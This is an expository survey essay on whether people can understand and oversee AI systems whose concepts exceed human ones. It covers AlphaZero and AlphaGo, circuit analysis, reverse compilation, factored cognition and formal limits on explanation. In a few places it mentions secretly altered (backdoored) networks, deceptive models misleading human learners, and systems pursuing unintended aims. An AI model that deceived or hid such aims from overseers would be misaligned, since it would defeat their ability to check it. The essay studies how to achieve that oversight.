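# Whether people can understand and check AI systems whose concepts exceed human intuition

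## What it means to check a system that knows more than you

Interpretability researchers look inside trained neural networks to learn what they represent and compute. One open question in the field is whether people can still oversee a network that solves problems using concepts no person has. Programs already play chess and Go better than any champion, and others predict a protein's folded shape from its chemical sequence, which people cannot do. The overseer of such a system, who judges its outputs (perhaps with AI help), knows less about the subject than the system does.

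An overseer can sometimes check a system that knows more than she does. A householder who knows nothing about locks can tell whether a locksmith has opened her door, but not whether he has kept a copy of the key. How much an overseer can check depends on what she is trying to find out and where the system's advantage comes from.

### Representations that nobody designed

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, uses the example of a network that sorts pictures into cats and everything else. A picture of 28 by 28 pixels enters as a list of 784 numbers. Each layer of the network then turns the list it receives into a new one:

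output = σ(W × input + b)

The layer's parameters are W, a table of weights, and b, a list of constants. σ is a simple nonlinear function, usually one that replaces every negative number with zero. The last layer gives a probability that the picture shows a cat. The parameters start out random, so the first answers are worthless. Training compares the answers with the correct labels, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. With enough parameters, such a function can come close to almost any pattern, a property called universal approximation.

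This procedure does not specify what the lists in the middle should contain. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but rarely understand the mechanisms it produces. The middle lists still come to encode information about the input, because a network that encodes something useful makes fewer errors. Such an internal pattern is called a representation. Training favours whatever works on the examples at hand, which may not be what a person would have chosen. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that recognised fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. They also mention a small network that learned to add numbers on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. The network developed a method based on Fourier transforms, which treats numbers as waves, whereas a person would add and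 carry. Researchers understood the method only afterwards.

Some representations are familiar. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, starting from random parameters and never seeing a human game. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) tested whether it had nonetheless learned human chess concepts. They took up to 100,000 positions from human games, recorded the network's internal numbers for each, and fitted a probe, which is a weighted sum of those numbers, to predict, for example, whether the side to move still has both its bishops. The probes mostly did badly on the untrained network, but for many concepts their accuracy began to climb steeply after about 32,000 training steps, so the network had acquired something close to those concepts on its own.

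McGrath's probes, however, test only whether a pattern in the network carries information about a property. That is the first of three conditions that Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set before a pattern counts as representing a property. The second is that the network uses the information, so that removing it makes performance worse. The third is that the pattern can misrepresent the property. For example, if a researcher copies the "both bishops" pattern into a position with one bishop, the network should start to treat the position as if it had two.

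Probing is also limited because it starts with a concept that a person already has and looks for a match. To find a concept nobody has named, researchers have to start from the network instead. They break it into parts, guess what each part does, and test the guess, which Sharkey and colleagues call reverse engineering. Single neurons, the obvious choice of parts, work poorly because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe, researchers can read every parameter and repeat every calculation exactly, and still not know how the network does what it does.

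### Four things an overseer may want

An overseer checking a single output may want to know whether it is right. She may also want a justification she can follow, or a good enough grasp of the concept that produced the output to apply it to the next case. Or she may want to know what the system is aiming at, because a correct answer can serve a purpose she does not share. People call all four "understanding", but she can have some without the others, even for a single chess move.

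The move comes from Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack a weakened Black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead plays Qc1, withdrawing the queen to the back row to regroup on the other side of the board. This takes pressure off the Black king and gives Black time to respond, but according to Schut and colleagues it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

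Someone who has never played chess can have good reason to think the move is right. AlphaZero's record will do, or the agreement of a second strong program. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this to trusting an oracle: the grounds for belief are the oracle's past successes, and the content of the answer plays no part. (In mathematics the grounds can be much firmer, since a formal proof checker can test every step of a proof that nobody has understood.)

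A justification can give someone a reason to accept a move without teaching her to find similar ones. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the chess study, prints the continuation that AlphaZero calculated for the move Qc1. Black's king steps up to g7, White's rooks move to e1 and c2, and White's bishop goes to a4 and later captures on c6. After eight White moves, White stands better. A decent club player can work through this line, try other replies for Black and satisfy herself that the plan works, but she may still have no idea how to find the next move like it. Even world-class players had this experience. One grandmaster, shown AlphaZero's solution to another position, called it a "very nice idea which is hard to spot". The printed line also may not match how the network chose the move. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that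 an explanation can reproduce a network's answers while its intermediate steps differ from those inside the network.

Schut and colleagues can describe the concept behind Qc1 only loosely, as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and they warn that any such label oversimplifies. A player who had absorbed the concept would look for similar regroupings in her own games. She would still have to calculate whether this one works, because that depends on what Black can do with the extra time. A player can also find the right move without grasping the concept. In the 2023 version, a grandmaster working on a different puzzle chose the same pawn move as AlphaZero, g4, but overlooked the slow build-up in AlphaZero's plan. On a later puzzle built on the same concept, the grandmaster considered AlphaZero's move and rejected it. This is limited evidence, from one player and two puzzles,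 but it shows that a right answer is poor evidence of a shared concept.

An observer can misjudge a system's aim even in chess, where White's goal is plainly checkmate. Human players with an advantage tend to simplify and finish the game before they tire or make a mistake, but Schut and colleagues note that AlphaZero's training did not penalize slow wins. A spectator who expects AlphaZero to hurry will misread Qc1 as hesitation. She could study the whole line without discovering her error, because a program built to win quickly might choose the same move if no faster plan worked. This does little harm in chess, where the rules define winning and the designers wrote down the training target. Where the target is vaguer, or the trained network has come to pursue something slightly different, an overseer could verify an answer, follow the argument for it, understand the concept behind it and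 still be wrong about what the system is trying to achieve.

### Longer search and better concepts

AlphaZero picks its moves using a neural network and a search routine. Given a position, the network produces, in one pass, a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The search routine plays out continuations and uses the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. Such a program could outplay people because it examines more continuations than they can, or because its network draws distinctions that they do not. Schut and colleagues divide the possible explanations into raw computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people lack. They study the last two.

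Chess endgame tables are an example of pure search. For every position with seven pieces or fewer, programs have computed the result of perfect play and stored it in a table. They work backwards from all the checkmates, finding every position from which a player can force one of them, then every position from which a player can force one of those, and so on. Some wins in these tables take more than five hundred moves, and grandmasters who play through them often cannot say why one move is better than another.

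And yet an overseer has little to fear from such a table. She understands the procedure that produced it. The rules are human rules, checkmate is a human concept, and a second program can confirm that each entry agrees with its neighbours. All she lacks is the time and memory to do the work herself. It may even be that there is nothing further to understand, because some facts about endgames have no explanation shorter than the table itself. If so, the machine has no insight that it could pass on. (Or a neat explanation exists and nobody has found it yet. The table cannot settle that.)

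In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, and its 37th move in the second game astonished Lee and the commentators. Go has far too many positions to tabulate, so AlphaGo's search relied on neural networks to choose which continuations to explore and to evaluate positions. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) suggest that the program may have recognised a general pattern on the board that people had never thought of, and they describe the concept behind the move as "yet to be understood". That is a conjecture about the program's internal workings. A more modest explanation is that move 37 may have been an example of a new style that good players can absorb by revising some of their ideas about Go.

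On either reading, the overseer faces a different kind of difficulty than she did with the endgame table. Even if she had unlimited patience and retraced AlphaGo's search by hand, she would keep reaching positions that the network rates as good, and at each one she would have to either see for herself why it is good or trust the network's rating. She has the same difficulty with the Qc1 line, which ends at "White is better" and not at checkmate. More time would help her judge these positions only if she could use it to acquire the concept, which is why only superiority through concepts raises the full problem.

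This kind of superiority is also the one to expect outside board games. The number of possible drugs or computer programs grows so fast with their size that no machine can try them all, so a system that does well must have some way of telling which few are worth trying. Sharkey and colleagues reasonably infer that when an AI system beats the tools people have designed in a scientific field, this suggests that it represents something about the world that people do not yet know. The advantage could still come from computing power, however. Knowledge and computing power also reinforce each other. McGrath and colleagues explain that during training, AlphaZero's network learns to predict the moves that its own search ends up preferring. After some thousands of games, the network can pick out, without searching, some of the moves that the program first found by long calculation.

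### Two sets of concepts

The concepts that people have form a set, H, which partly overlaps with M, the set of machine concepts. A machine concept is a distinction that a system represents and uses, whether or not anyone has a word for it. Schut and colleagues use the same letters more broadly, to include knowledge and abilities. They place familiar ideas such as king safety in the overlap, and offer move 37 as an example of something in M but outside H. They complain that interpretability research has mostly tried to fit M into the overlap.

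The overlapping circles are a simplification. Hewitt and colleagues doubt that the overlap contains many exact matches. A network may have a representation that rises and falls with the sentiment of a text, and researchers may label it "sentiment", but on close inspection they would probably find that it differs systematically from the human concept. A concept that an overseer wrongly believes she shares with the system could mislead her more than one she knows she lacks. The circles also don't show how much each concept matters. A system might have thousands of concepts that humans lack and hardly use them, or it might depend on a single one for every important decision.

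The question concerns the concepts in M that lie outside H. People might learn them, so that H grows. Someone might translate them into terms people already have. Hewitt and colleagues allow that a description in ordinary words may exist for any concept, though it may be very long and clumsy. People might also find ways to check what a system does without sharing its concepts.

There are three competing views. The first is that people can build up to a machine's concepts in layers, learning each new concept from those they already have. The second is that some machine concepts are alien, meaning that in practice nobody will put them into terms people understand. The third is that it is a mistake to insist that a person hold the explanation, and that an algorithm should hold it instead.

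## The view that people can build up to a machine's concepts in layers

Optimists think an overseer could reach a machine's concepts through layered understanding, in which a person learns a hard concept through intermediate ones, each learnable from those before it. A student learns differential equations this way. She learns what a function is, then what it means for a function to change at a certain rate. After that, an equation relating a quantity to its own rate of change is a fairly small step. For this to work with a neural network, a person has to be able to grasp the pieces of the network's calculation and put them back together. There is a good deal of evidence that networks can be divided into such pieces, at least in places. It is much less clear whether people could reassemble the pieces of a concept very foreign to them.

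### Turning a network back into code

Programmers write source code that people can read, and a compiler translates it into processor instructions that almost nobody can read. Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI and later one at Anthropic, pictures interpretability as the reverse process, which would turn a trained network into readable code. Hubinger (2019) described this view in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* after long discussions with Olah, but cautioned that the account was an interpretation. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, but it would do what the network does and people could understand it.

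The kernel runs to tens of millions of lines, and presumably nobody has read them all. A maintainer knows one part closely, such as the code that handles files, and relies on short descriptions of what the neighbouring parts do. When something breaks, someone can trace the fault down through the layers to the line that caused it. The overseer of a reverse-compiled network would be in much the same position, able to examine any part of the program without ever holding all of it in her head.

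Olah's confidence comes from experience with image networks, which seem to learn meaningful features (properties of the input that the network represents). Olah thinks anyone willing to put in enormous effort, inspecting every neuron if necessary, could understand all of these features. Olah's team tested its tools with an auditing game. One researcher secretly alters a network, for instance so that it labels pictures containing both a cat and a dog as rifles. Another has to find the alteration by examining the network's internals, without looking at its mistakes. Even Olah expected networks to stop being readable somewhere past human ability, where their concepts would still be clear-cut but alien to people.

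The number of features is a more immediate worry, since a large language model may have many millions. Olah writes in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles from Anthropic, that he hopes features come in families, so that whoever understands one member largely understands the rest. One such family is a set of neurons that respond to the same curve at different angles. But most of the known families come from image networks, and researchers have had a harder time finding such structure in language models.

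### Replacing a piece of the network

Researchers who think they understand part of a neural network may be mistaken. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped to develop training from human feedback, favours a demanding test in which researchers replace that part with an algorithm that people wrote and fully understand, then check whether the network performs as well as before. Christiano (2021), in *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, argued that success would provide stronger evidence than people have for anything else they think they know about neural networks.

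The best example at the time involved InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Some of its neurons respond to curved edges, each at a particular angle. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out from the weights how the network builds these curve detectors from the line and edge detectors in earlier layers. They then used this account to set the weights of an artificial version by hand. Its neurons responded to test curves much as the originals did, across a range of sizes and orientations. According to Christiano, Olah avoided looking at the original while first writing the replacement, to reduce the risk of copying it.

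In a preliminary experiment, they put the hand-written neurons into InceptionV1. Switching off the network's own curve detectors had lowered its accuracy by 3.3%, and the hand-written ones recovered half of that loss.

Christiano liked the experiment but had several doubts about the result. The sample was small enough that noise might account for some of the effect. Recovering half the loss is also hard to interpret. Silencing a neuron may do a network unusual damage, because the later layers never learned to work without it. If so, a crude stand-in with roughly the right statistics might also recover half the loss. A replacement that did at least as well as the original would be far more convincing. Curves may also be among the easiest things in the network to understand. But the researchers had not tried very hard. Their version worked in greyscale, for example, while the original responds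 to colour, so Christiano expected more effort to bring much cleaner results.

The inventory of curve detectors also turned out to be incomplete. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes a search with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a list of numbers x inside the network as a sum:

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction representing one feature, fᵢ(x) measures how strongly that feature is present, and b is a constant. Only a few features are active for any one picture. This search found several more curve detectors, which researchers had missed because they had been examining the network one neuron at a time. Since people overlooked part of such a well-studied family, an overseer should be slow to believe that any list of features is complete.

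### Circuits since 2025

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) describes the most literal reverse compilation so far of a circuit, a set of connected parts in a network that together carry out a task. The researchers studied small transformers, the type of network behind language models. They first rewrite the network as a program with practically the same behaviour, using a simple programming language that mirrors a transformer's operations. This program follows every path that information can take through the layers, so its length grows exponentially with the number of layers. The researchers then delete whatever makes no difference and replace tables of learned numbers with simple named operations. They accept the result if it matches the network on at least 90% of inputs.

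One four-layer network had learned to find the most frequent character in a string. Its first translation into a program had 16,201,616 lines, and pruning cut it to three. The short program counts how often each character appears and uses the counts as scores, so the most common character gets the highest score.

The method worked only on networks that had learned a general rule. Huang and colleagues trained their networks on strings of up to about 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150. On eight of eleven algorithmic tasks, they obtained networks that handled the longer strings. They decompiled all eight of these but none of the other three. On a set of formal languages, they decompiled nine of the fourteen networks that generalised. A network that relies on many special cases may have no short program to find. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model would reduce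 to a simple program, because its training text is so varied, but they think parts of it might.

Researchers can also train a network to be readable from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For a set of 20 simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text equally well. One circuit, with twelve nodes and nine connections, closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early layer computes one number that is positive at any opening quotation mark and a second that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later component uses the first number to locate the opening mark and copies the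 second to the end of the string. The model still did the tasks when the researchers froze everything outside the circuits at its average value, but it did badly without the circuits.

The most persuasive result comes from a circuit that tells nested lists from flat ones by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause the model to close a nested list wrongly. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Someone who had only attached plausible labels to the circuit's parts would probably not have predicted this failure.

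However, each of the three circuits that the team studied by hand took about a day of a researcher's work, and the team had picked them for their apparent simplicity. Sparse models are also very inefficient to train, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the leading systems. They are also only partly readable. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) switched off single weights, noted where in a text the predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. A weight passed if, on fresh text, restoring it only where the rule applied brought back at least three quarters of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else brought back no more than a quarter. About 15% and 10% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models passed reliably, against 1.5% and 0.4% in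 two ordinary ones. Such a rule describes when a weight matters but does not fully explain what the weight does.

Christiano guessed that machines could eventually automate the steps a person takes in understanding a network, and his replacement test has since been partly automated. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had a language model write Python programs to replace attention heads, the components that move information between words. The full set of programs cost about $150. Across three language models, replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16% on average.

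This result is less of an improvement on the curve result than it sounds, because the researchers replaced the best-matched heads first, and many of those do very little. In one model, deleting heads worked as well as replacing them with programs until about a quarter were gone. In the other two, replacing them worked better than deleting them, however many were replaced. The programs also reproduce only where a head draws its information from, and the learned weights still determine what it carries over.

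The evidence from a large commercial model is patchier. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model therefore uses an intermediate concept of its own, which is encouraging for people who hope to follow it one layer at a time. But the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried. It also relies on a more readable substitute for the model, which captures the original imperfectly.

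The researchers already had the concepts of quotation marks, bracket depth and Texas when they began. Networks may mostly use familiar concepts for such tasks, or these may simply be the circuits that people can recognise. Either way, this work shows that networks contain separable, intelligible parts, but so far it provides little evidence on whether people can learn to understand parts that use unfamiliar concepts.

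### Factored cognition and Ramanujan

The circuits above are also tiny. The concept behind AlphaZero's retreat Qc1 might involve thousands of such pieces, and a person could understand each of them without understanding what they do together. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) formally requires that the meanings someone assigns to the parts combine to give the observed behaviour of the whole. Its framework scores an explanation on its faithfulness and complexity, but does not guarantee that a person can combine those meanings.

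Christiano expects many neurons in powerful systems to be "complicated messes involving unfamiliar concepts", of which a person can grasp only one small aspect at a time. People could still aim to write an algorithm that they fully understand and that performs as well as the network. Christiano suggests that whether they can do this may depend on the same thing as factored cognition, the broader hypothesis that people can build arbitrarily complex thinking by combining understandable parts in understandable ways.

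One version is called HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". A person receives a question and may hand smaller questions to copies of herself, who may do the same. The result is a tree of people, each doing a short piece of ordinary thinking. If factored cognition holds, a large enough tree could work through whatever a machine works through, so no one person would need to hold the machine's whole concept in mind.

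The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan is the standard difficulty for this idea. Zhu (2019), in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, retells the story of a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n lies between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of one house, x, add up to the same total as the numbers to its right. Setting the two sums equal gives

x² = n(n + 1)/2

and the solution is house 204 in a street of 288. Anyone can check this, since both sides come to 20,706. A patient person could even find it by trying every street length in turn. Ramanujan instead replied at once with a continued fraction, an expression of fractions nested inside fractions, which solved the whole class of such problems. Asked how, he said that he had seen at once what form the solution must take. He had then wondered which fraction of that form it was, and "the answer came to my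 mind".

Zhu grants that explicit, step-by-step reasoning is enough to verify Ramanujan's work. Ramanujan left nearly 3,900 results, and mathematicians have since proved almost all of them. But as far as Zhu knows, nobody since has reasoned the way Ramanujan did, and Zhu sees no reason to think that a tree of people breaking questions into smaller ones would reproduce his intuition. If an AI system had this kind of intuition, the people in the tree could check its theorems but would not know what had led the system to them, so the system would still have knowledge that its overseers lacked. This hardly matters for a finished proof, but it matters a good deal if the system acts on an intuition that nobody has proved.

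An optimist can answer that the tree should study the system itself, work out how the intuition operates, and then reason the same way. A commenter on Zhu's post thought this plausible but possibly very expensive. Disentangling an opaque algorithm may require new theory, so the effort could grow much faster than the size of the calculation under study. (Another commenter suggested a cheaper policy, which is to treat as suspect any calculation that people cannot understand within a fixed multiple of its length. That is safer, but it means giving up on the hard concepts.)

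The history of mathematics gives some support to both sides, since mathematicians did build up towards Ramanujan's ideas in layers, but it took them generations. His results opened new fields, and later theories showed that some of his remarks, which had looked like stray observations, were deep. Mathematicians were still making such discoveries in 2011 and 2012, more than ninety years after his death.

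### Intuition as a library of primitives

Harth proposes an explanation of what the tree of people lacks. *Intuition* (Harth, 2020) starts from the claim that intuition is not a special way of thinking. On Harth's account, nearly all thinking consists of steps whose inner workings the thinker cannot see, and people say "intuition" when they cannot explain a result afterwards. Someone who catches a ball cannot see the calculation that told her where it would land, yet she would not credit intuition. She knows that 8 times 5 is 40 without any conscious steps, but she could justify it by adding. If she feels sure of a conjecture and finds a proof two minutes later, she cites the proof instead of intuition, although the proof is not what convinced her.

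Harth uses the term "cognitive primitive" for a step that a mind performs at once and cannot itself break down further. Different people have different primitives. A programmer may know a power of two that others have to reach by repeated doubling. A chess professional can glance at a position and know roughly how promising it is. Ramanujan had a primitive that took him straight from a certain kind of problem to its solution, which most people could not find in a month.

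Factored cognition splits a problem into a tree of smaller questions, but at every point in the tree someone has to work out in her own head what follows from the answers. That step relies on her primitives, the basic concepts she thinks with, which the scheme cannot split up. It must therefore either give people new primitives or manage with those they have. New primitives seem to come from talent and from seeing a great many examples, often over a whole career. Harth doubts that the popular figure of 10,000 hours is literally true, but considers anything in that range impractical for a scheme in which many people each think briefly. Recruiting experts gives the scheme better primitives to start with, but it will not add many more.

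The dilemma is serious for HCH. It is weaker against layered understanding in general, because a real overseer can study for years, as chess professionals do. It does show that layered understanding requires long study, which may still take too long, since ten years of training would be of little use for overseeing a system that its developer replaces within one. Much therefore depends on whether something can help people learn new primitives faster.

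### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt and colleagues think researchers should coin new words, or neologisms, for machine concepts. Once a concept has a name, people can combine it with others and build on the result, as a layered approach requires. People who lacked the word "house" could describe one each time they wanted to mention it, but they would struggle to get as far as "houseboat" or "courthouse". Chess players have named forks and pins, and discussions between grandmasters would be much longer without such terms.

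A useful new word must be neither too specific nor too general. A word for the exact position of every chair around one table would rarely be used, and a word as broad as "thing" conveys almost nothing. The concept also has to lie just beyond what the learner already understands. Hewitt and colleagues call this condition proximity and take it from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's work on what a pupil can do with help but not yet alone. An unfamiliar word also reminds researchers not to assume that a machine's concept of "sentiment" is the same as their own.

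Hewitt and colleagues added new words to a language model's vocabulary without changing the model's other weights. One word let users control the length of responses and another made the responses more varied. Both convey human concepts to the model. A third word stands for the model's own concept of a good response, and using it in prompts helps people see what kinds of response the model rates highly. Only this third word conveys a machine concept to people, as an overseer needs, and she could at least approach that concept from her own idea of "good". As Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge, people can refer to a concept without understanding it. Naming a primitive makes it easier to practise and discuss, but people still need to practise using it.

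Their argument also conflicts with Olah's programme. They point out that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm C. elegans but still don't meaningfully understand the worm. They argue that reverse engineers choose parts that suit the network, and that nothing ensures people can understand those parts. The bracket circuit is a fair counterexample on a small scale, because its parts led a person directly to a correct prediction, though the researchers had chosen that circuit because it looked simple.

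### The model as teacher

A language model might also help explain itself. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that the model hold an extended conversation with a person, estimate what she knows and where she is confused, and choose its explanations accordingly. They call this agentic interpretability and contrast it with inspective methods, which examine the network's internals. They imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk. If it finds that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play, it would introduce a new concept under a name like "super_chess_37", set puzzles to match, and answer questions.

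A tutor like this would address Harth's dilemma fairly directly. Most of the effort of learning a new primitive goes into working through examples, and well-chosen examples with immediate corrections should reduce the number a learner needs. Experiments would have to show by how much, and researchers have so far run few in which people learn machine concepts. Kim and colleagues offer a proposal without results. They expect even measuring success to be hard, because the learner's replies shape the lesson and no two conversations will be alike.

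The bigger problem for oversight is that people learning from a model depend on its honesty. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may miss important behaviour in a deceptive model, and that inspective methods may suit high-stakes safety work better. They suggest combining the two in what they call open-model surgery. Researchers would question the model while switching parts of it off or turning them up, so a false account would have to stay consistent with what they could see inside. This might well expose a model that lies clumsily, but it requires people who can interpret the network's internals, a need that learning from the model was supposed to reduce.

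### Understandable in principle

All these proposals rest on the belief that there is something to understand. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), who are otherwise very pessimistic about AI, give the most emphatic recent defence of this belief. In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that people can in principle understand intelligence. Claims that science can never explain something have a very poor record. Scientists once thought, for example, that chemistry could never account for life. Intelligence also shows regularities. Much the same genes that gave people brains for making hand axes gave them brains that could design nuclear reactors, which would be strange if every task needed its own unrelated machinery. The physicist David Deutsch goes further and holds that people are universal explainers, able to understand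 anything that can be explained.

They add that researchers already understand a good deal, such as how to define the simplicity of a hypothesis and weigh it against the evidence. People also fully understand some superhuman systems. They wrote Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, by hand, and can inspect any piece of its code and see how it fits with the rest. But Deep Blue owed much of its strength to the number of positions it could search, so it resembles the endgame table more than AlphaZero. It shows that people can understand a machine that beats them, but it doesn't show that they can acquire a concept they lack.

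Yudkowsky and Soares think that scientists who understood intelligence in general might still not understand a particular language model. They compare intelligence to fire. Chemists understand what fire is and why it happens, but nobody can predict which splinter of a log will become the first ember to float away. Similarly, the machinery behind one of a model's behaviours might be scattered over a thousand places in the network, with no short description of the whole, and might still be hard to understand after decades of study. A general science of intelligence would therefore only partly help an overseer, who needs to understand the particular system in front of her. Yudkowsky and Soares also think that humanity is nowhere near having such a science, and they conclude that scaling up something like ChatGPT to superintelligence would be an extremely bad idea.

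## The view that some machine concepts will stay out of reach

Even with a general science of intelligence, an overseer might face a system that relies on a concept she cannot acquire. Pessimists expect this. They argue that training favours useful distinctions whether or not people can grasp them, that more capable systems will need more complicated ones, and that no explanation can overcome the limits of the human mind. All of these premises have some support, but the formal results people cite for them prove less than they seem to.

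### Alien concepts and explanatory optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a machine concept alien if it matters to the system's computation and is "effectively untranslatable" into human terms. An unfamiliar concept need not be alien. For example, the concept behind AlphaZero's retreat Qc1 is not alien if a strong player could acquire it through hard work or a good explanation. A concept whose only description would take a thousand years to read still counts as effectively untranslatable, because no one could use the description.

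Interpretability can succeed, in their view, only if alien concepts are rare or unimportant. They turn this into a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence "within some explanatory complexity class". In its weak form, they can understand most of it. People may use as much time as they need, along with memory aids and good explanations. The idea comes partly from computing, where any universal computer can simulate any other if it has enough time and memory. Perhaps any mind above some threshold can likewise understand any other mind of its class. It also owes a good deal to Deutsch, who told Scientific American, in *Is science infinite?*, that "nothing worth understanding will always remain a mystery". (A great deal hangs on "worth understanding" there, as it does on "important" in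 the principle.)

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give no argument that the principle is true, and invite others to prove or refute it. One vital concept that nobody could translate would refute the strong form. To refute the weak form, someone would have to show that alien concepts account for most of what a system does. Neither test is usable yet. Nobody has defined the complexity class, so a defender could always reply that the system in question falls outside it. And if researchers fail to translate a concept, they may just not have found the right explanation yet. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that a convincing case against even the weak form should lead interpretability researchers to reconsider what they work on.

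### Where alien concepts would come from

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay from the University of Chicago, describes several pressures that could lead AGI to learn concepts unlike human ones. There may be many good ways to divide the world into concepts, and people use the ones that suit their needs and brains. For a hard task, other concepts may work better than any that people have. The underlying structure of the world may also be so unlike the human picture of it that a system moves away from that picture as its predictions improve.

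These pressures should affect some concepts much more than others. Once a system can reliably pick out dogs, there may be no better way to do it than by the features people use, so a more advanced system has little reason to change. Physics is different. People have replaced their basic physical concepts several times since the ancient Greeks, and a system that did physics better than people would probably replace them again. A system may also invent concepts for a particular activity, as people invented the pawn for chess, and someone who has never taken part in the activity would have no use for them. (Whether the concepts of stronger systems really do move away from human ones is something researchers can measure.)

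The essay compares such a system to a physicist who arrives in the year 500 with a bag of electronics and has to explain how they work. The comparison shows that explaining something can be hard, but not that some concepts are beyond human understanding. People in the year 500 had much the same brains as people today, and their descendants learned electronics. Supporting the pessimistic view would take an example of a concept that later generations couldn't learn either.

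### Why a short explanation must be wrong somewhere

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an AI system as a function f from inputs to outputs. An explanation is another function, g, which approximates f and is simple enough for people to grasp. Rao measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the function. According to Rao's Complexity Gap Theorem, if

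K(g) < K(f) − c

where c is a fixed constant, then g gives a different answer from f on at least one input.

The proof is by contradiction. If g agreed with f on every input, they would be the same function, and the shortest program for g would also compute f. But that program is shorter than the shortest program for f, which is impossible.

The theorem implies that an explanation much simpler than the system must be wrong somewhere, but not where, how often or by how much, so it doesn't settle whether the errors matter. A short program like those of Huang and colleagues could fail on a tenth of inputs and still show people the rule the network mostly follows. But the errors may instead fall on the few rare inputs that matter. In Olah's auditing game, an explanation of the altered network could be right about nearly every picture and still be useless to the auditor because it left out the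 pictures of a cat with a dog.

Kolmogorov complexity is also a poor measure of what people can understand. Rao counts every function below a certain complexity as interpretable, but the shortest program for a task may be cryptic while a much longer one is easy to follow. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a similar point about zip files, which are shorter than the originals but don't obviously help anyone understand them. There is also no general method for computing Kolmogorov complexity, so an overseer usually cannot tell how complex her system is; a network with a trillion parameters might have a far shorter equivalent.

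Rao concludes that no regulator can have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret and negligible error together. The gap theorem alone does not support this, because one wrong answer among billions may be negligible. Another of Rao's results is more encouraging for an overseer who is judging a single output, and so needs an explanation that holds only for similar inputs. For any given complexity, the best local explanation is at least as accurate, in the worst case, as the best global one. This is nearly obvious, since the worst error among similar inputs cannot exceed the worst error among all inputs, and it does not show whether a good local explanation would be short.

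### Why a powerful predictor must be complex

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, studied programs that read an endless sequence of zeros and ones and guess each next digit. (Shane Legg later co-founded DeepMind.) A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg proved that if a predictor p can learn every computable sequence of complexity n or less, then

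K(p) > n − c

for some constant c. The predictor must be roughly as complex as the hardest sequences it can handle.

To prove this, Legg takes any predictor and builds a sequence in which each digit is the opposite of the predictor's guess, so the predictor gets every digit wrong. If the predictor always guesses 0, for example, the sequence is all 1s. The program that generates the sequence is just the predictor plus a short instruction to flip its answer, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. Every predictor therefore fails on some sequence about as simple as itself, so only a complex predictor can learn all sequences up to a high complexity.

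The theorem applies to predictors that learn every sequence up to some complexity, so it doesn't show that more capable AI systems must be harder to understand. A simple predictor can learn many complicated sequences. For example, a program that always guesses 0 will learn a sequence that starts with a million random digits and then continues with zeros forever.

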